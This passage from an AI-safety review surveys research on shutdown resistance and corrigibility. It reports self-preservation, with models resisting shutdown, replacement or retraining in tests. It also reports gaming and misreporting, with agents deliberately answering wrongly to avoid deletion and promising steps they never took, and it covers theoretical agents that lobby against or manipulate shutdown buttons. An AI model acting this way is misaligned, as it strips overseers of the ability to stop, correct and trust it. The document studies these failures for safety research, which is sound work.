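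An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because developers usually train models to give the system prompt more weight.

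### Conflicting instructions

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear indication of which took priority. When they told three models that shutdown came first and explained how to carry it out, the resistance disappeared, even when they added that a more capable system would replace the model. In another test, the shutdown command arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. Stopping at that point could no longer hurt their performance on the task, so the exit value E and the continuation value C were about equal.

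These results make it unlikely that the three models had a strong drive to survive that overrode their instructions. They do not explain why o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 nearly always chose the task when the instructions were ambiguous. A reward for finished tasks could have taught them that preference. Ambiguous instructions and training could both have contributed, since conflicting instructions leave a model with a choice and training can determine which option it prefers. Clearer wording helps only in situations that a developer has foreseen.

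Thorstad adds that the experiment covered one harmless task and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. The results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

### Stop requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks by inserting stop requests into recordings of coding agents at work. The model under test reads a recording up to the request, then stops, postpones or refuses. Before responding, it can check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. Seven models received six versions of the request at ten points in each of 150 tasks, making 63,000 tests in all.

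The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in existing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed stopping, refused to stop or issued more commands for its task.

| Response | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 96.8% | 90.3% | 96.7% |
| Non-compliant | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
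| No clear decision | 2.4% | 6.0% | 1.9% |

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of non-compliance, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, but the SWE-chat tests were hard to distinguish from real use. When two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, the SWE-chat tests averaged 0.79, genuine transcripts 0.81, and the two benchmarks at least 0.95.

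Older models did much worse in a small experiment reported in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026). GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were checking a server's state when a notice told them to halt, and they did not stop in any of 40 runs. In half the runs, the notice appeared in the output of the agent's own commands, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it appeared as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time, but only after finishing the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs even though the notice was in the command output.

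Munirathinam also tested notices that told agents not to start. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 of these runs, which suggests that agents are harder to stop once they have begun. Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in only 11 of 20, which does not fit this pattern. A program that ended the run as soon as a halt notice appeared worked in all 120 trials with six models, while the models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120. The program takes the decision away from the agent without changing what the agent gains by continuing.

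### When the agent has to decide about itself

Agents behave differently when a principal leaves the decision to them. For *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to deal with a problem, and the right solution would shut down, replace, restrict or retrain the agent. Agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse that outcome in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes across 15 models. In 70% of those episodes, the outcome the principal needed did not happen.

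Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, 64%, but in ShutdownMod's tests with the signature check, its average non-compliance was at most 1.1% in each of the three settings. A model that obeys a direct order may therefore still be a poor judge of when it should be switched off. Zhang and colleagues designed most of their scenarios to pressure the agent, for example by making deletion permanent and oversight unlikely, so the rates do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Some cases are also debatable. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable.

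The agents resisted most often when they had to give up access or computing power, in 69% of episodes. They resisted shutdown less often.

### Doubt about who is asking

An agent that reads files and web pages may come across a stop request that its principal did not send. Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran the same six requests on the two benchmarks. They also planted false stop requests in the data that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Stopping in response to these requests would be a mistake.

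They report large falls in non-compliance with the check, but the two sets of runs use different scoring. Without the check, every response that registered no decision counts as non-compliant. With it, such a response counts only if the model went on with its task. The share of responses that stopped is a fairer comparison:

| Model (Terminal-Bench) | Stopped, with check | Stopped, no check | Stopped for a false request, no check |
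|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |

On average, the share that failed to stop was about 17% without the check and 10% with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, failed to stop more often with the check. A fifth of its responses in that condition gave no clear decision, so it may have had trouble with the more complicated set of options.

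Without a check on whether requests were genuine, the models that stopped most reliably for genuine requests were mostly also the easiest to stop with false ones. Qwen ignored every false request but failed to stop for almost half the genuine ones. Some of what looks like resistance is therefore caution, which developers encourage because an agent that obeys any text it reads is easy to hijack.

Doubt about whether the request is genuine does not explain every failure to comply. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. The figure was 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench.

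### The reasons agents give

Biyani and colleagues had another model label the reason stated in each non-compliant response. The table gives percentages of those responses.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12 | 22 | 26 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| The request looks suspicious | 8 | 39 | 21 |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 2 | 0 | 19 |
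| No reason given | 52 | 24 | 9 |
| Other | 12 | 10 | 18 |

The fourth row looks more like a misunderstanding of the options than resistance. One might expect the first two rows from a model trained only on whether it finishes its tasks, but they are weak evidence that such training is the cause. A model can learn to write "the task comes first" from human text, where people often say such things when interrupted. Training can also strengthen the habit of continuing without teaching the model to mention it, and on SWE-bench about half the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

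Agents' statements can also differ from their actions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, statements matched actions in only 43% of the episodes in which agents resisted. In another 35%, the agent promised to take the step its principal wanted but never took it.

Experiments that change the situation and check whether behaviour changes give better evidence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held a clinic's only copy of some notes. With the notes present, most of the resistance seems to have protected the clinic. In another comparison, a high score on a knowledge test would lead to the agent's replacement and deletion. The agent deliberately answered wrongly in 24% of episodes, compared with 5% when the score had no consequences, a difference that is harder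 to explain as loyalty to a task.

The two kinds of resistance also respond to different changes. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, resistance that cited its own fate fell from 10% of all episodes to 3%, while resistance that cited the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent cut resistance that cited the task by about half and did not change resistance that cited the agent's fate. The stated reasons are therefore some evidence of which features of a situation matter, but they do not identify the training that made the model sensitive to those features.

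### Is the reward for finishing responsible?

If only a finished task earns a reward, an interruption loses more expected reward as the chance of success rises. A model that had learned to act on this incentive should resist more as its work nears completion, and stop resisting once it has submitted the result. ShutdownMod tests this roughly, because it varied when the request to stop arrived.

On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, as expected from the incentive. On SWE-chat, it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% just after the middle and ended at 1.9%, but this average combines opposite trends. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1% to 9%, while Qwen's fell from 22% to 3%, largely because Qwen called fewer of the later requests suspicious. Position in a recording is also only a rough measure of how much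 work remains.

Non-compliance also varied across the six stop requests. One request said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes, so finishing had no further value. It produced the least non-compliance in all three settings, between 0.3% and 1.1%. In the runs without a signature check, a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget produced the most, 21% on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. Some agents treated this warning as a reason to hurry, although it told them to stop immediately. However, the requests differed in several ways, including who seemed to be sending them.

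*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found a similar dependence on the task without sending any stop requests. It tested ten models on tasks that had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. Some of the shortcuts interfered with a planned shutdown. The models took a shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure could not succeed, but telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models may have been pursuing a learned reward or giving too much weight to the assigned task, and the benchmark cannot distinguish the two.

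A prompt can also change what agents seem to treat as success. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents recognise for themselves that they should abandon an analysis because a prerequisite has failed, which is harder than obeying a request to stop. After the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that a justified stop counted as completing the task, it stopped correctly in 79% of such cases, up from 23%. It also stopped more often when it should have continued, and its accuracy on those cases fell from 82% to 67%. The same message left DeepSeek V4 Pro at 23%. In a smaller replication, a prompt that stated only the rules for prerequisites raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 25 points. Pressure to complete the task therefore seems to explain much of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour but little of DeepSeek's.

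### Resistance learned from text

Models can also learn to defend their operation without any reward. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to imitate replies that treated continued operation as worth preserving. When asked whether it was alive, for example, the model would say that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The training data contained only single replies, but the behaviour carried over to longer conversations about shutdown and replacement. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly against shutdown but did not refuse or deceive. The experiment therefore shows that imitation can produce arguments against shutdown, but not that it makes agents disobey.

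Ordinary human writing might have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found models acting to preserve other models. The researchers suggest the models may be reproducing a human tendency to protect others, though this is only one possible explanation.

Some evidence suggests that reward training matters too. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, which found that models with more training on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Those results come from questionnaires, and the study varied the amount of training, not how the training scored an interruption.

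### An experiment that would isolate the objective

No published experiment seems to have changed how training scores an interruption and then measured whether the model stops when told to. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It trains language models with two different rewards, one of which (DReST) is meant to make them neutral about when they shut down. But it measures how the models choose between longer and shorter runs, not how they respond to a request to stop.

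A direct test could start from one model and train several copies on the same coding tasks in a closed environment. Stop requests would arrive at random moments, and the copies would be able either to stop or to carry on. If a copy carried on, it would earn 1 for passing the final checks and 0 otherwise. The copies would differ only in what they earned for stopping:

- The first would earn 0, as if it had failed.
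- For the second, the developers would mask the run, which in effect gives it the average score of the other attempts.
- The third would earn its estimated chance of success just before the request.

A fourth copy, trained on these tasks without any stop requests, would show how the model behaves after ordinary training. Suppose the average score is 0.6. The table shows how much each of the first three copies would gain by stopping.

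| Score for stopping | Chance of success 0.9 | Chance of success 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Masked | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Expected value | 0 | 0 |

If the training objective causes the behaviour, the first copy should learn to keep working after a stop request, especially when it is close to success. The second should keep working when the task is going well and stop readily when it is going badly. Training would not push the third towards either continuing or stopping, so it should respond much like the fourth. If all four copies behaved alike, the cause would probably be the original model's training or the prompt. The researchers could estimate the chance of success by restarting each interrupted run several times from a saved state, without the stop request, and counting how many attempts succeed.

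The final tests should use new tasks and new wordings of the request to stop. Every request should carry a signature that the agent has already verified, so that the sender is not in doubt. Half the prompts should also state that stopping takes priority over the task. If the first copy resisted only when the prompt lacked that statement, the objective would have taught it a preference that clear instructions can override. If it also resisted when the prompt included the statement, clearer instructions would not be enough to make it stop.

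The experiment would have to be large, because current models rarely fail to stop. Detecting a rise in non-compliance from 1% to 2% with 80% reliability takes about 2,300 independent tests per copy. ShutdownMod ran 9,000 tests per model but drew them from only 150 tasks, so many were not independent. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times for each scoring rule.

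## Does paying an agent for lost reward make it neutral about shutdown?

The off-switch game relies on the agent's uncertainty about its goal. In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed a different approach, called utility indifference, which compensates an agent for the reward it loses when someone shuts it down. As Carey states the principle, an agent that shuts down should receive the reward it would have expected if it had kept running.

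Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out a version with three steps. The agent acts, someone either presses a shutdown button or doesn't, and the agent acts again. The designer supplies a normal objective N for the agent's task and a shutdown objective S, which is high if the agent switches itself off. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores N. If someone does, it scores S plus a correction

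f(a) = 𝔼[N | no press, a] − 𝔼[S | press, a],

where a is the agent's first action and 𝔼 is the average the agent expects.

Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, so the correction is 8. If p is the probability of a press, the agent expects

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (2 + 8) = 10,

whatever p is. In Thornley's model, an agent with the same two values gained 3.2 points by preventing a press. With the correction it gains nothing, and if blocking the button costs even 0.01 points, it leaves the button alone. After a press, the correction is a fixed sum that depends only on what the agent did earlier. The agent can then raise its score only through S, so it shuts down.

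A fixed correction of 8 would not keep the agent neutral, because the value of continuing can change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. If the value of continuing rises to 30 while shutdown is still worth 2 + 8 = 10, the agent gains by preventing the button press. If the value of continuing falls to 5, the agent gains by causing the press. In a longer interaction, the designer's program therefore has to recalculate the correction after every action and observation.

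*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same idea to any planned change of reward. In its example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, it does best by giving wristbands to everybody, including teenagers. This earns about 0.99 points per guest, compared with 0.50 for judging ages as well as it can. The paper's remedy is to correct the reward when the robot moves from the door to the bar, by subtracting the reward the robot expects from serving drinks and adding whatever it could still have expected from its work at the door. The robot then gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

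Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent has no reason to protect this correction, because deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full later reward, which would give the agent a small incentive to keep the correction.

### Planning as if nobody will press the button

With the correction, the agent's expected score is 𝔼[N | no press, a] whether or not someone presses the button, so it no longer depends on p or S. Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, the agent chooses exactly as if it had only the normal objective and believed that nobody would ever press it.

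Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief. They prove that if an agent can't influence an event, and its reward is constant whenever the event happens, the agent acts as if the event were impossible, so it would bet against the event at any odds.

In the second row of the table, the agent in the example saves 0.01 points by building machinery that ignores stop commands. In the third, it accepts a bet that adds 1 point if no request comes and subtracts 1,000 if one does.

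| Choice | Value if no press | Value if press | Correction | Score either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery that people can stop | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Machinery that ignores stop commands | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |
| Bet that nobody will press | 11 | −998 | 1,009 | 11 |

The agent prefers machinery that can't be stopped over machinery that can, and would accept the bet even if the shutdown button were 99% likely to be pressed. This is because the correction grows to offset any harm an action does to the shutdown outcome.

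Soares and colleagues set five requirements, which Nayebi (2026) still uses to define corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause a press, should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and should otherwise pursue its normal objective. The second row of the table shows a violation of the requirement about other agents. For the same reason, the agent won't put any effort into keeping its button working, although Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists this among the aims of such a design. Warning its principal that the button has come loose, or that its program contains an error the principal would want to know about, takes time and earns the agent nothing unless the normal objective happens to reward it.

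This failure is hard to repair because two of the requirements conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a pursuer of N before a press must take the extra 0.01 points. If designers want it to give up points for stoppable machinery, they have to decide how many. They also need to set a limit, since otherwise the agent might use everything it has to check repeatedly that it can shut down.

### Pressing the button after bad luck

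The correction also leaves the agent some reason to influence the button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it could first build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so 𝔼[N | no press] is 10. After tails, the agent receives a correction based on that 10, as if the coin had landed heads.

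The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent has arranged to get as much reward from shutdown as from winning. *All the indifference designs* attributes the problem to the use of conditional probabilities. An agent will make an event less likely if this raises its reward given the event, because the calculation leaves out the drop in the event's probability.

An arm and a coin are harmless, but an agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people press it. And if people tend to stop the agent just when things are going well by its own standards, it gains by changing that tendency. Soares and colleagues suggest this problem might be solved with counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would happen if someone set the button's state independently of the coin.

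### Compensation that starts too late

Carey's examples show that when the designer calculates the payment also matters. They again use the game in which a faulty agent misreads a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The agent obeys a shutdown command in one state, the button state, but can avoid going there.

A large fixed reward for shutting down makes both the faulty agent and the working agent stop, so the human gains nothing from either. Carey then sets the reward equal to what the agent would expect to receive from the button state onward if it carried on. This makes the agent neutral about shutdown once it reaches the button state, but not about whether to go there. Suppose the faulty agent expects 54 points from the button state. If a detour around that state loses the agent 0.1 points, it goes to the button state and lets the human shut it down. If the detour gains it 0.1 points, perhaps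 because it can reuse the button's parts, it takes the detour, and no instructions from the human can bring the average result above zero.

The designer could include the value of the detour in the payment, but the agent would then be exactly indifferent, and its choice would be undefined. The agent could let the human decide whenever two options tie. But shutting down would tie with the best alternative in every button state, so the agent would have to ask about every such decision, which defeats the purpose of letting it act by itself. Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

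### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, moves the calculation to the moment when people press the button. The paper tests this in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars for 2 points each or ten electric cars for 1 point each. People are due to press the button after the sixth step, and from then on the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car it builds. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

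Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press, and with enough lobbying power it delayed the press for the rest of the run. Holtman's correction gives the agent a reward when someone presses the button. This reward equals the value of continuing under the normal objective minus the value of continuing under the new one, both calculated from the state of the factory at that moment. With the correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards, however much lobbying power it had.

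The calculation also handles the mechanical arm better because it doesn't go back to the moment before the press. Holtman offered agents a gamble that would produce either 20 cars or none, with an arm that pressed the button after a loss. An agent with a correction modelled on that of Soares and colleagues accepted even when its chance of winning was 30%. Holtman's agent declined at 30% and accepted at 60%, because its choice depended only on the odds and not on the arm.

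The agent still planned as if nobody would press the button. When it had the chance at the sixth step, it stopped production to improve the petrol line, which it then never used. At the third step, it would not give up one car to protect its ability to build electric cars, and it later stood idle for the rest of the run. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 points for any state in which an agent with the new objective could not expect to earn at least 5. With this penalty, the agent protected its electric production and avoided building a second petrol line that nobody could stop. The penalty would not prevent an unstoppable line that made only petrol engines, because the new objective counts finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer stoppable helpers anyway, since their own plans may change, but the proof does not cover this.

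Holtman proves that the agent follows the normal objective before a press and the new one afterwards, under three conditions. The agent must be able to keep its reward function intact, and neither its rewards nor the world's response to its actions can depend on which reward function it is running. When the last condition was dropped, the agent exploited the correction. The correction subtracts what a hypothetical agent with only the new objective would earn, so the real agent gains by making the hypothetical one fail. It built a device that would stop electric production only if it detected the hypothetical agent's reward function. The device never went off in the real factory, but it increased the agent's reward from the correction, and the agent lobbied for an earlier press to get that reward sooner. A revised correction removes this loophole.

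An offer of six free petrol cars was also enough to make the agent delete its correction. Holtman added a penalty for changing the reward function, which raised the required offer to about 5,000 cars, but a very large penalty could make an agent devote many resources to defending itself against remote dangers such as meteorites. The agent would press or disable the button if doing so raised that step's production by 1%, which is another form of Carey's detour. Holtman proposes making interference harder. For example, the agent could need a regular signed message to continue with its normal objective, and treat a missing message as a button press. To disable this button, it would have to forge the signature or break into the centre that sends the messages.

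### Obeying requests and knowing when to stop

Taylor's 2016 proposal, causal indifference, uses the counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues had suggested. The agent maximises the value it would achieve under N if someone fixed the button as unpressed, plus the value it would achieve under S if someone fixed it as pressed. For the choices in the table, the stoppable machinery scores 10 + 2 = 12, the unstoppable machinery 10.01 − 1,000 = −989.99 and the bet 11 − 998 = −987, so the agent now chooses the stoppable machinery. It gains nothing from the mechanical arm either, because fixing the button as unpressed leaves the coin equally likely to land heads or tails.

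The agent still has no reason to tell its principal anything that bears on whether to stop it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define what a principal would need in addition to a neutral agent. They set the human's utility so that 0 is neutral, and call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience. If someone imposed a shutdown request, the agent would certainly shut down, along with any other agents it had created.
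- Vigilance. The agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, stopping has a higher expected utility than continuing.
- Caution. Shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

Caution is needed because an agent could make itself indispensable. For example, if it held the only copy of a hospital's records, even a vigilant human might never ask it to stop.

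A shutdown-aligned agent, by contrast, stops whenever stopping is better for the human, whether or not anyone asks. Every shutdown-instructable agent is also shutdown aligned, but the reverse is not true. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot manipulates a user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It stops exactly when it should, so it is shutdown aligned. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the same behaviour gives them a utility of −1, and they would be better off with the chatbot switched off. An obedient chatbot that didn't manipulate the user would still serve them after this change.

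Shutdown instructability and shutdown alignment both guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0, provided the shutdown-aligned agent is also cautious. Shutdown alignment needs less supervision, but shutdown instructability protects people when the agent has misjudged their values or they change their minds.

Compensating an agent for lost reward does not by itself guarantee that it will obey shutdown requests. Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference, a form of this compensation, produces a weaker form of shutdown instructability, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually occur, but only under strong assumptions. Pursuing the normal objective must happen to keep the human vigilant and leave the agent able to obey, and shutdown must never be harmful. Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to choose a course of action that leaves it able to obey, so not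 every course of action has to. It still assumes that the human stays vigilant and that shutdown is never harmful.

A designer could impose all three conditions as constraints on the agent, but vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility, and a designer who knew that utility could simply have the agent maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, using tools that detect lying, and favouring actions whose effects are small or reversible. They expect some of these to fall short because the definition requires vigilance with certainty.

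### Learning despite interruptions

The designs so far assume an agent that already knows how its world works. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) ask how repeated interruptions affect an agent that is still learning. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator switches the robot off outside and carries it in to protect it. A box outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, which the operator did not intend.

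Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as well as if none would ever come again. Whether it does depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and a related method, Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

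- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q among the actions available in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, earning a reward of 0, and the operator makes it stop. Its estimate for going outside was 8. Its estimates for what it can do once outside are 10 for carrying a box and 2 for stopping. The discount factor is 0.9, and each update moves the estimate halfway to the target.

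| Rule | Target | New estimate for going outside |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 8.5 |
| Sarsa | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 4.9 |

If sorting boxes indoors is worth 6, a single interruption makes the Sarsa robot prefer to stay inside. The Q-learning robot still prefers to go out, because its target uses the best available action, whatever the operator made it do. Safe Sarsa, the modified version, replaces the forced action with one drawn from the robot's own policy. If that action is carrying a box, the new estimate is 8.5, as with Q-learning. Like bootstrapping at a truncation, this credits the agent with the reward it expected without the interruption.

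The proof for Q-learning requires a finite environment in which the agent can reach every state from every other, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state. An operator who always stopped the robot at the door would prevent this. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions, with a probability that shrinks over time. In one version that satisfies the proof's conditions, the agent ignores an interruption with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, which is 10% on the hundredth visit and 1% on the ten-thousandth. This is a drawback for an emergency stop, because the agent ignores interruptions most often when it is inexperienced and most likely to need them. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the probability could shrink faster without losing the guarantee.

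### Several learners on the same road

When there is more than one agent, giving each a safe learning rule is not enough. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, both of which get more reward for going fast. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close behind that braking might cause a crash. Bob's car is never interrupted, but it can learn from the front car's interruptions to follow too closely, despite a small penalty, because this stops Adam from braking.

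El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions leave agents able to explore and do not change what an agent learns from a given step, given the current estimates, the state and the actions covered by the agent's estimates. Agents can meet these requirements with Q-learning if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they observe only their own, because they then treat another agent's forced behaviour as its normal behaviour. Agents that observe only their own actions can still meet the requirements if they can detect interruptions and remove the affected observations from their data.

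Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias, as masking whole runs does in policy-gradient training. But El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that after their method prunes the data, each action leads to any given next state with the same probability as without interruptions.

### An agent that sees the interruption coming

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from interruptions, and it does not stop the agent from planning to avoid the ones it can predict. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that can earn 1 point per step by moving to a second state, or 0.9 per step by staying where it is. In the second state, an operator interrupts it at least half the time, and an interrupted step earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 with them, while staying is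 worth 1.8. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays where nobody will interrupt it, even though it would obey any interruption that occurred.

Q-learning avoids this only because its estimates leave the interruptions out. A system that has read about off switches and can predict what its operator will do might account for interruptions in its plans before anyone has interrupted it. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, including policy-gradient methods, can easily be made safely interruptible. These methods don't need estimates of what the best next action would have earned, so there may be no equivalent of the small change that makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

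An agent should plan for some interruptions. If an operator switches a robot off at two o'clock every night, the robot should put down what it is carrying beforehand. An agent that has learned to act as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do so.

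## Can an agent be trained not to care how long it runs?

Utility indifference pays an agent just enough to make stopping worth the same as continuing, so a small error in the payment tips the balance. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a kind of neutrality that small errors cannot upset. The proposal concerns an agent's preferences between trajectories, which are complete courses of events up to the moment of shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it meets two conditions:

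- It has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose the agent's job is to earn money for its user. It prefers a ten-step run that earns $50 to one that earns $20. It has no preference between the ten-step run that earns $20 and a hundred-step run that earns $5,000.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when it can have either, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

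### Why a bonus does not tip the choice

Indifference is one way to lack a preference, and even a tiny bonus ends it. Someone who is indifferent between two $10 notes will take whichever one comes with an extra cent. Thornley calls the other way a preferential gap, which some bonuses don't end. A customer might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random when the mint comes with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No set of scores describes this customer, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint while mint with chocolate chips scored higher than plain mint.

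No bonus gives an agent that satisfies POST a preference between runs of different lengths, although a large enough one would decide the choice for most people. The proposal therefore avoids Thornley's 2024 theorem, which assumes that an agent's preferences are complete. The fact-finding agent in that theorem's example could be neutral about only a few pairs of short and long runs, while an agent that satisfies POST is neutral about all of them. It has no common scale for comparing the exit value E with the continuation value C.

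A known weakness of incomplete preferences is that a trader could lead an agent through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. For example, a customer who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either and pistachio, might trade the mint with chocolate chips for pistachio and then the pistachio for plain mint. A capable agent might therefore complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it, so it has no need to change its preferences.

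### What follows for shutdown

Thornley argues that picking at random between lengths wouldn't make an agent resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between two certain lengths. If it blocks a stop command, someone may still stop it early, and if it doesn't, it may still run for a long time. Blocking the command changes how likely each length is, but not which lengths are possible.

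For such options, Thornley proves a condition called Neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another at every possible length, and better at one or more, the agent chooses it, however likely each length is. The proof assumes POST and some conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet. The main one is that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, a customer with no favourite among the flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

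In one of the paper's examples, the agent's only goal is to make paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it makes one fewer paperclip but is much more likely to reach a second step.

| Option | Total if stopped after step 1 | Total if stopped after step 2 | Chance of a second step | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because allowing shutdown yields more paperclips at each run length (1 rather than 0, and 3 rather than 2). The argument also works for better goals than making paperclips. Thornley therefore presents POST as a further line of defence in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals.

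Neutrality does not settle cases where one option is better at one length and worse at another. With some further assumptions, Thornley proves a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses the option X with the highest sum

u(X | length 1) + u(X | length 2) + …

where each term is the utility it expects if the run has that length. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of the length. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ leaves these probabilities out, so it acts as if it could not change them. Developers can still make some lengths count for more than others by choosing the scale of each term.

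With equal weights, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ counts what it would lose if someone pressed the button, so it refuses to bet that no one will press it when it could lose more than it could win. An agent with utility indifference, by contrast, acts as if shutdown will never happen.

### Where the guarantee stops

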